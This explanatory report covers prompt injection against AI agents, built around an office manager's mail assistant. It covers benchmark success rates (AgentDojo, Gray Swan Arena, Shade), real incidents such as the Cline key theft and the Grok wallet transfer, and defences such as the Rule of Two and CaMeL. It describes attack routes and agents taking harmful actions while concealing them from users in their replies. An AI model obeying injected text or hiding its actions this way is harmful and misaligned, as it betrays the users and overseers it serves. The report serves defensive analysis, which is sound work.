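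Operators can set fixed limits without having to identify an attack, but these limits also stop harmless jobs. In tests by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, a limit on consecutive tool calls interrupted all 60 harmless jobs of 8 to 12 steps. A 10-cent spending cap stopped nine of 24 longer jobs. In each case the agent had already passed nine of its ten checkpoints, so the operator paid for nearly the whole job and the user got no result.

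One alternative is to watch how fast the context grows. One such rule stopped only two of 1,050 harmless runs, and it was the first of four limits to trigger in 40 of 41 recorded attacks. But recorded attacks can't adapt to the rule, and when the researchers constructed sessions that grew slowly enough to avoid it, the other limits had to stop them.

Another option is to release more money as the agent makes progress, provided that software checks the progress without relying on reports from the agent or the tool. Agents finished 22 of the 24 longer jobs this way, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. However, they could also spend up to 16 cents instead of 10, so the extra money alone may explain the improvement.

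The operator can limit the loss without knowing the cause, because a cap works the same way on an attack, a bug and a very large request. The cause matters for the next step, since an attack calls for blocking the source of the text, a bug for a repair, and a large request for a bigger budget. The manager can often help decide whether to raise the budget. If the assistant pauses and asks to spend another dollar on three years of timber quotes, she can judge whether the comparison is worth it. If it asks for another dollar to send the foreman two lines about Thursday, she will know something is wrong, though not whether anyone intended it.

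## How often attacks succeed in tests

Suppose the company that sells the mail assistant tells the manager that only 0.5% of attacks on it succeed. This is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal in a test. She can learn little from it until she knows how the company ran the test. For one recent model, the rate rose from under 3% to over 90% when the testers used a stronger attacker.

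### What a test has to fix

A tester first has to decide what the attacker is trying to achieve. Suppose the tester sends the assistant 200 emails, each meant to make it leak a bid. The assistant searches for the bids in ten cases, and in four cases it emails a bid to the attacker. In one of those four, its reply to the manager gives no hint of what it has done. The success rate is 5% if a search counts as success, 2% if the attacker has to receive a bid, and 0.5% if the manager also has to remain unaware.

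Testers then need a way to judge each attempt. A short program can check whether a bid reached the tester's address, but a person or another model has to decide whether a reply gives the manager a hint. Two judges may disagree about the same reply.

The attacker's knowledge also affects the result. Testing with published attack texts shows whether the model resists those texts, but its developer may have used them in training. An attacker who can see the model's responses and rewrite the text will usually succeed more often.

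Finally, the tester has to choose how many tries the attacker gets and how to count successes. If the tester attacks 40 jobs 200 times each, the tester can report the share of the 8,000 attempts that succeeded, or the share of the 40 jobs on which at least one attempt succeeded. The second figure is never lower than the first and is often far higher.

### From 11% to 81%

Researchers still compare defences on AgentDojo, a test that a group at ETH Zurich published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. While working on an ordinary task for its user, the agent comes across text containing instructions for a second, malicious task. Each attack gets one attempt and succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

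In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted its attacks. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 81% of the time.

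Both tests used the same model. The 11% success rate was a fair measure of how well the old attacks worked, but it didn't reliably indicate what a motivated attacker could do. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the victim's setting.

CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, rising to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. These averages count sending a harmless email to a stranger the same as running a malicious program. Running the program was among the tasks with a high success rate, while stealing the user's largest files, which would do far more damage than the email, had a low one.

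Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these figures now matter mainly for what they show about testing. One response was to have many people invent the attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. They used both direct and indirect attacks, and the indirect ones succeeded more often.

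### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A second competition dealt only with indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes, and several model developers and the US and UK institutes helped design it. Excluding duplicates, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

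Each scenario began with a recorded conversation in which a user had asked for something ordinary. The participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email body or a code comment. The harmful action was close to the agent's real job. In one scenario, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the participant had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary.

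Attacks succeeded against every model tested, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates for two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0% and 1.3%.

More capable models were slightly more robust, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded less often against Kimi K2, at 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Perez and Ribeiro found in 2022 that more capable models were easier to attack, but that doesn't seem to hold for these models.

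| Setting | Scenarios | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that call tools such as mail or shopping | 18 | 4.82% |
| Agents that use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 8 | 3.13% |
| Coding agents | 15 | 2.51% |

The ranking of the settings is uncertain, despite the precise percentages, because participants chose what to attack. It also varies by model. Dziemian and colleagues write that every model except Opus 4.5 was most vulnerable when calling tools, but in their figures, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded much more often when it used a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%). They suggest that attacks succeeded less often in the coding scenarios because these came from real coding sessions, which may resemble the models' safety training.

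Participants knew much more than a stranger who emails the manager would. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, and could see which tools the agent had already used, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single-message attack. The organisers also switched off written reasoning in most of the models and asked vendors to turn off external filters, so a finished product might resist more attacks.

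Calling these rates an "upper bound" is too strong because they average over all participants, including people with little experience. A skilled attacker with the same information could do better than the average.

### Attacks the user doesn't notice

Unlike earlier tests, the competition required most attacks to stay hidden from the user. Users usually read only the agent's final reply. They could read the record of its tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

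In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program determined whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed the attack. In some scenarios the model also scored other points, such as whether the reply misled the user. The attack needed a score above 7 on every point. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the model.

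This requirement lowers the rates a good deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the second judge:

$$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085$$

Opus 4.5 concealed only 24% of the harmful actions it took, so its rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% figure is the relevant one for theft, because once the assistant sends a bid to a stranger, the firm has lost it whether or not the reply mentions it. Concealment matters more when the manager could still repair the damage, for example by opening a deadline email once she knew about it.

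The success rate depends even more on which attempts are counted. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it to the judges. They submitted only 67,634 attempts, and 12.8% of those succeeded, four times the share for all attempts. Counting all attempts seems fairer, since a real attacker's failures count too, but it may miss a few successes that participants didn't recognise and so didn't submit.

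### Attacks that move between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

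Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting some basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. The scenarios may also explain part of the pattern. Opus 4.5 failed in relatively few of them, presumably the easiest to attack, and attacks in easy scenarios would do well against any model.

An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim uses would do best to practise on a robust one. A tester who tries attacks collected from weak models on a strong model will make it look nearly perfect. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes, more hopefully, that comparing the differences between models can help users choose one.

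Some attacks also needed very little adjustment, so not every agent needs its own carefully written attack. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

An attack that had worked on a model in the competition often failed when Dziemian and colleagues tried it on the same model again. The competition had judged each attempt only once, so an individual success or failure is weak evidence, though the totals should be steadier.

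### How a low rate can still mean many failures

Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants found a successful attack in 13 of 37 scenarios. The organisers left four of the 41 scenarios out of these results because those four came from a preliminary round. Participants found successful attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced.

Repetition explains much of this. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success ($p = 0.005$), the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, the formula from the lamp shop example. That is about 39% for 100 attempts and 92% for 500.

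Both figures assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful. Attackers who learn from failures would raise them, but some scenarios are much harder than others, which lowers them. If attacks succeed 1% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but after 500 attempts on each scenario, attackers will have succeeded in just under 50% of them, not 92%.

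This holds in general. If scenario $i$ of $n$ has success rate $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average, then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right] \le 1-(1-\bar{p})^k$$

The two sides are equal for $k$ above 1 only when all the scenarios are equally hard.

The Arena results fit this account. Twelve thousand attempts over 37 scenarios is about 324 per scenario. At a uniform success rate of 0.5%, attackers should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they did so in only 13. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, which probably explains some of the gap. Learning seems to have had less effect, since successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. For several models, successes sped up at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone had found an attack worth reusing.

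The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives other figures for the same model, from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. A single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success was 33.6% with ten attacks and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten, which is close, but 99% for 100, which is far too high.

A seller could truthfully quote any of these figures for Opus 4.5:

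| What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|
| Arena attempts that caused the harmful action and met the other criteria, such as concealment | 0.5% |
| Arena attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden or not | About 2% |
| Reruns of attacks that had beaten at least one model in the Arena | 2.5% |
| Single attacks from the benchmark of very strong attacks | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten attacks from that benchmark | 33.6% |
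| Arena scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 35.1% |
| At least one success in 100 attacks from that benchmark | 63% |

The manager can't learn from any of them whether summarising her mail is an easy job to attack or a hard one. To find out, someone would have to test her assistant on the jobs she gives it.

### Later rounds of the Arena

Gray Swan has kept running competitions, and developers now publish results from them in system cards, which describe their tests of new models. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports tests with 1,804 attacks from the first half of 2026, covering 37 scenarios. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on many models.

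A single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1, and 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of at least one success. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 6.5% for the earlier Fable 5. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others fell between 24% and 53%.

The comparison has some weak points. Participants in a competition tailor their attacks to the models they target, so Anthropic left those models out. That makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote these attacks for the models on the list. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their special protection against injection, and Anthropic doesn't know what protection the other developers' models had. Anthropic also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

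### The same model against a stronger attacker

For this reason, Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new ones. It later built a stronger version, with longer training on more varied attacks, and used it on the same 40 scenarios. These are the results with the models' reasoning switched on and without Anthropic's additional check for injections in tool results:

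| Model | Older Shade: attempts | Older Shade: scenarios | Stronger Shade: attempts | Stronger Shade: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older version of the attacker, but much less safe against the newer, stronger one. As in CAISI's experiment, the first results reflected the attacker's limits as well as the model's.

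The Fable 5.1 figures include many answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes a request to that model when a filter detects content related to hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the filter had removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 may have faced the weaker attacks. The combined figure for both models is more relevant to users of the product, because they get the fallback too.

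The additional check reduced the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The check would greatly help an operator whose agent reads a single planted text, but it would help much less against an attacker with 200 tries.

Anthropic calls the threat model behind the stronger attacker highly permissive because Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's setup and risks discovery with every attempt. That is fair, but an attacker who buys the same product can practise on it in private. The 0.1% from the fixed set of attacks seems closer to what a stranger would achieve by copying texts from the web, and the 57% to what a well-resourced specialist might achieve after long preparation. Most real attackers presumably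 fall between the two, but the tests don't show where.

### No setting is always the safest

According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the agent used a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt.

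By September the pattern had reversed for Anthropic's newer models, at least against Shade. Fable 5.1 did badly in coding, but Shade succeeded in only two of 2,800 attempts against it in graphical tasks. The fixed set of attacks gave the opposite result for the same model, succeeding mostly in graphical tasks and very rarely in coding. In the Arena, agents had been most vulnerable overall in ordinary tool calls. So an operator can't assume that one kind of agent is safe because it did well in one test.

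Very low attack success rates also make model rankings unreliable. In the graphical tasks, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two succeeded against Fable 5.1, in different scenarios. Fable 5.1 therefore ranks higher by attempts but lower by scenarios, though with so few successes these differences are probably due to chance.

A faulty setting can also distort the results. Gray Swan discovered that the models' reasoning was on in some runs in earlier system cards, although it had labelled those runs as having reasoning off. Anthropic's September card uses the corrected settings. Anthropic has since released a successor to Fable 5.1, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the successor in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

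### OpenAI's and Google's models

OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder. Relying on the human testers alone would have made the models look much more secure.

In August 2026, OpenAI published separate success rates for direct and indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. TechRepublic adds that these are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use.

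The direct figure of 0.05% needs particular caution. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the figure partly measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol learned to resist that attacker. The model may do worse against an attacker that works differently, as Opus 5 did when Gray Swan retrained Shade.

Newer figures suggest a modest improvement. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's October figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The 2.87% success rate for indirect attacks is about a quarter lower than against GPT-5.6 Sol, if the tests were the same. OpenAI's September system card describes another model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

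These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the companies used different attackers and scenarios. Comparisons can be unreliable even when the attacker is the same. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan used Shade on 85 recorded jobs from coding and personal agents. The Beam developers advise caution in comparing models, partly because Shade had been trained against Claude. An attacker trained against one company's models may be less effective against other companies' models, making them look safer than they are.

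Google's newer models have resisted attacks better in third-party tests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. PromptArmor says its November 2026 benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one known to have recorded any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, a still newer model. The company sells security services and benefits if customers worry about such attacks. But if it is right, anyone who looked only at the other benchmarks would have seen a success rate of zero for that model.

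## What has been recorded outside tests

A test can measure how often attacks on the office manager's assistant succeed, but not how often anyone will attack it. There are four kinds of real-world evidence, and they support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' disclosures in live products | A product people used had a flaw that someone could exploit | Whether anyone except the researchers did |
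| Injected text on the public web | People are planting instructions, and what they want from them | Whether any agent obeyed |
| Attacks with victims | Somebody suffered a loss, and roughly how large it was | How many other victims never found out |
| Adverts for criminal tools | Sellers expect a market | Whether the tools work and whether anyone buys them |

EchoLeak, the Azure DevOps flaw and the four July disclosures that Constantin counted are all of the first kind. The number of disclosures depends partly on how many researchers are looking and which products they choose, so a month with many disclosures doesn't necessarily mean there were many criminal attacks.

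### Injected text on the web

*AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes Google's search for injected text in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. Software first picked out pages containing well-known injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then assessed the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. Phrase matching alone was not enough because most of the matching pages were harmless, often articles or research papers about prompt injection.

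Many of the real injections were pranks, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or to recommend their business over others. Some wanted to keep AI agents away, and one sent agents to a page that never finishes loading, a small denial-of-service attack.

Google classed two groups as malicious: attempts to steal data and attempts to destroy files on the user's machine. The attempts to steal data were few and especially crude. Google judged that most of the people responsible were individuals running experiments or playing pranks, and found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

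The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no count of malicious pages, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The monthly snapshots also vary in size, and Google does not say whether it corrected for that. The figure is reasonable evidence of growing interest, but it does not show how likely an agent is to encounter such a page.

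Khodayari and colleagues give a better idea of the base rate, using a crawl made in October 2025. Of the 15,387 injected instructions they confirmed across all their sources, 157 tried to trigger damaging commands and only 13, on ten pages, tried to steal data. Even if all ten pages came from the main archive of 1.2 billion addresses, they would make up less than one in 100 million.

The researchers also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injected text. Compliance with the injected text peaked at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text. It was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model identify where the text came from.

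These scans miss most social media, which Common Crawl leaves out, and private email, which no web archive contains. Someone who wanted the building firm's bids would put the instructions in an email to the manager rather than on a public page that her assistant might never read.

Some of the text on live sites has a clearer criminal purpose. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* covers injections on live websites. One was on a scam page, aimed at people who may never have used an agent, and was meant to get the page's advert past an AI reviewer.

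Forcepoint, another security firm, found the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. But according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### Confirmed losses

Losses from two attacks in 2026 are well documented. In one, computers installed software their users hadn't asked for, and in the other, a bot gave away money.

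The first involved Cline, a coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, running on Claude, to sort bug reports. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* says that a security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, and that Cline did nothing until Khan published it on February 9. Cline then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the keys it used to publish its software, but it deleted the wrong key and left an exposed one active.

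On February 17, someone used that key to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate personal agent. The version was available for about eight hours. Cline says the attacker took no user data, and it rates the effect on users as low. This was mostly luck, because the attacker could have added a harmful program instead.

*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Fewer people may have been affected, since one developer can download a program several times. Cline's account explains how an attacker could have used prompt injection to reach the publishing keys, but includes no record of the attacker doing so. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* accordingly says that the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. That is still the most likely explanation, because the key the attacker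 used was among those the flaw had exposed.

In May 2026, an X user stole cryptocurrency from a wallet belonging to Grok, xAI's assistant. The wallet had been created automatically by Bankrbot, a bot that makes cryptocurrency transfers when account holders request them on X, and Grok could control it by posting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass it on to Bankrbot. The message was an order to transfer 3 billion tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker had first sent the wallet a digital gift that unlocked its ability to make transfers.

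The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 and classifies the case as actual harm to property. Bankr says it has recovered about 80% of the funds and that the rest is in dispute, which would leave $30,000 to $40,000 unrecovered.

The attacker in this case wrote to Grok directly, so the theft is closer to direct prompt injection than to an injection planted in an email. It also involved privilege escalation, because an agent that could only post messages passed a request to another that could move money.

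The best-known cases of data theft, such as EchoLeak and the later Copilot flaws, are still researchers' demonstrations. But data theft is easier to miss than the theft of money, which changes a wallet's balance, or the installation of an unexpected program, which shows up on the computer. When a bid is stolen, it is copied, and the original is still in the manager's folder.

### Tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes adverts on closed criminal forums for tools that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected text. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. The calendar tool requires the least action from the victim, because some calendars add an invitation before the user accepts it, and an assistant may then read it while summarising the week.

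Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would process the text in one of the sample PDFs. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, noted in November that Proofpoint had not shown that the advertised attacks were widely used. The tools still matter because a buyer needs less skill than someone who writes and hides the injection without help.

Proofpoint also reports that criminals have attacked AI systems less than many security leaders expected, and suggests this is because deceiving people still works very well. A criminal who can already get a firm's bookkeeper to pay a false invoice has little incentive to learn how to fool her AI assistant.

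### OWASP's vote and OWASP's data

Security practitioners nonetheless worry most about prompt injection, which again came first in OWASP's August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement, but this one also used data. According to the software security firm ReversingLabs, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then used automatic classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail.

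The practitioners' vote had a weight of 75% in the final ranking and the incident data 25%. OWASP kept the data's share low so that one unusual year could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For illustration, suppose that each risk gets a score between 0 and 1 from the vote ($V$) and another from the incidents ($I$). Its total is then

$$S = 0.75V + 0.25I$$

A risk with the maximum vote score and nothing in the incident data gets 0.75. A risk with the maximum incident score would need a vote score of at least two thirds to match that, so first place mainly reflects what practitioners fear.

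Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident data alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By contrast, misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom among practitioners, and it rose from ninth place to seventh in the list. Practitioners' rankings and the incident data matched much more closely on excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third.

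OWASP explains the gap by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this view, the count is low because spending on defense works, and incidents would rise again if that spending were cut.

The low count of recorded incidents could be due to defences, or attacks could so far have been rarer than people feared. The count alone doesn't show which is right, because either would produce it. If defences explain it, there should be many serious attacks that failed, and some that succeeded against small firms that can't afford a security team.

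Most of the evidence on attempts suggests that serious ones were rare, at least up to early 2026. Google found mainly pranks and experiments, Khodayari and colleagues found almost no attempts at data theft, and Proofpoint saw criminals continuing to target people. Tests in which persistent attackers got past well-trained models also suggest that defences can't fully explain why so few successful attacks have been recorded. If many skilled people had been attacking real systems, more of them should have got through. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. That is hard to reconcile with defences having stopped many attacks, unless most of the protection comes from controls outside the model.

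SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a much higher figure from a report by the security firm Check Point, whose detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed. That is roughly a thousand times the share of web pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found injections. The two shares are not directly comparable, because one counts prompts and the other counts web pages, and a detection may be a false alarm or a failed attack, as Google's experience with phrase matching suggests. But the rise came after both web scans, so attacks may have become more common since then.

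A low rate in the past is also only weak evidence that the rate will stay low. Google expects more and better attacks because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to lower their costs. Google, Proofpoint and sponsors of the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) such as WitnessAI all sell security products, so they have some interest in predicting more attacks, but the argument about costs is sound.

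### Why the counts are unreliable

OWASP's incident data mixes researchers' disclosures with actual harm, because vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone has used them against a victim. EchoLeak has an entry, for example, although Microsoft knew of no attacks that used it. A low rank for prompt injection in this data therefore doesn't directly measure how often attacks happen.

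Many flaws never get an entry. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can fix a flaw without customers installing anything, so it may see no need for a public identifier or an announcement. Outsiders then learn about the flaw only if its discoverer publishes it. Cline left Khan's report unanswered for 39 days. If Khan had stayed silent, the February attack might have looked like an ordinary key theft.

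Lan and colleagues found that a hijacked agent's reply usually looks harmless, so victims may not notice an attack and report it. One of the calendar invitations that Proofpoint describes also includes an instruction for the agent to delete the planted text afterwards, which would leave an investigator with less to find.

Even a reported prompt injection may be classified as something else. Of the five reports that the AI Incident Database lists for the Cline case, one calls it a suspected cache-poisoning attack, after a later step in which the attacker tampers with stored build files. Another calls it a supply chain attack, which is a separate entry in OWASP's list. A bid sent to a stranger could count as disclosure of sensitive information, and an unwanted payment as excessive agency. If a classifier assigns each case to a single entry by its outcome, prompt injection will have few cases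 even if it started most of them. This could explain part of OWASP's gap even if defences are weak and attacks are common.

Counts can also be too high. The theft from Grok's wallet appears in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, with different loss estimates, so anyone who merged the two lists without reading the entries could easily count it twice.

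## Which controls limit which threat

Nobody knows how often attackers will target the office manager's assistant, and no developer can promise that its model will resist every attack. NIST, the NCSC and OWASP therefore all broadly advise designers to assume that someone will eventually fool the model, and to limit the consequences. Training, marking and detection make a successful injection less likely, but David C warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

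### Fewer tools, narrower rights and fixed destinations

The easiest safeguard is least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs. The operator's software can turn off the sending tool when the agent is writing a summary, and limit file search to the address list when it is working on the timber job.

The manager's own login gives the agent too much access for this task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A separate login for the agent would partly establish this.

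The operator can also limit where data may go. In the test by Lan and colleagues, a list of permitted domains stopped every request to a server not on it. The equivalent for mail is a list of people the assistant may write to. The assistant then can't send a bid to a stranger, but the bookkeeper is on the list, so it can still send a false payment request in the manager's name. For this reason, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns against treating mail to colleagues as safe.

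### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a rule for deciding what to take away. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a job needs all three and can't be split into sessions with fresh contexts, the agent must not work without supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

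The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but isn't limited to data theft, since C also covers actions such as deleting a file.

Meta uses a mail assistant as its main example. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, but the building firm would then miss enquiries from new customers. Removing B would cut the assistant off from the mailbox it needs. The remaining option is to restrict C by letting the assistant write only to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft. An agent can also change which of the three it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently shutting off outside communication before it opens internal systems.

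Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. The rule doesn't cover lesser harms, such as false information in a reply, and it fails if the human supervisor approves everything.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how to build agents with such limits. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so each of their designs gives up some tasks in return for protection.

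| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through planted text |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Get the planted document misclassified |
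| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Corrupt the values that the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading models | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer through whatever text remains |

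The last pattern mostly protects against direct injection. If a customer asks the lamp shop for a price and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount, the model first turns the message into a database query. The software then deletes the message, so the model writes its reply from the query and the price alone.

Map-reduce suits a request to collect this month's invoices. A model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice, but the file's author could have achieved the same result by sending a fake invoice.

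The dual-LLM pattern is older. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed it in April 2023.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the choice and order of a mail and calendar assistant's actions are very unlikely to need to depend on untrusted data, so they expect planning first to have little downside. The timber job is a counterexample, because the supplier's email led the assistant to the council's page.

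### CaMeL and the timber delivery

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines a program written in advance with a record of where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL repairs a weakness in the dual-LLM pattern. In that pattern, the model that reads documents has no tools, but it may still have to find an email address in one, and planted text can make it return the wrong address.

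Suppose the operator rebuilds the mail assistant with CaMeL. The manager again asks whether the supplier has confirmed Thursday's delivery and wants the foreman to know. A planning model, which sees her request but no mail, files or web pages, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = search_inbox("timber supplier")
answer = ask_reader("Is Thursday's delivery confirmed?", mail)
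address = search_files("site foreman's email address")
send_mail(to=address, body=answer)
```

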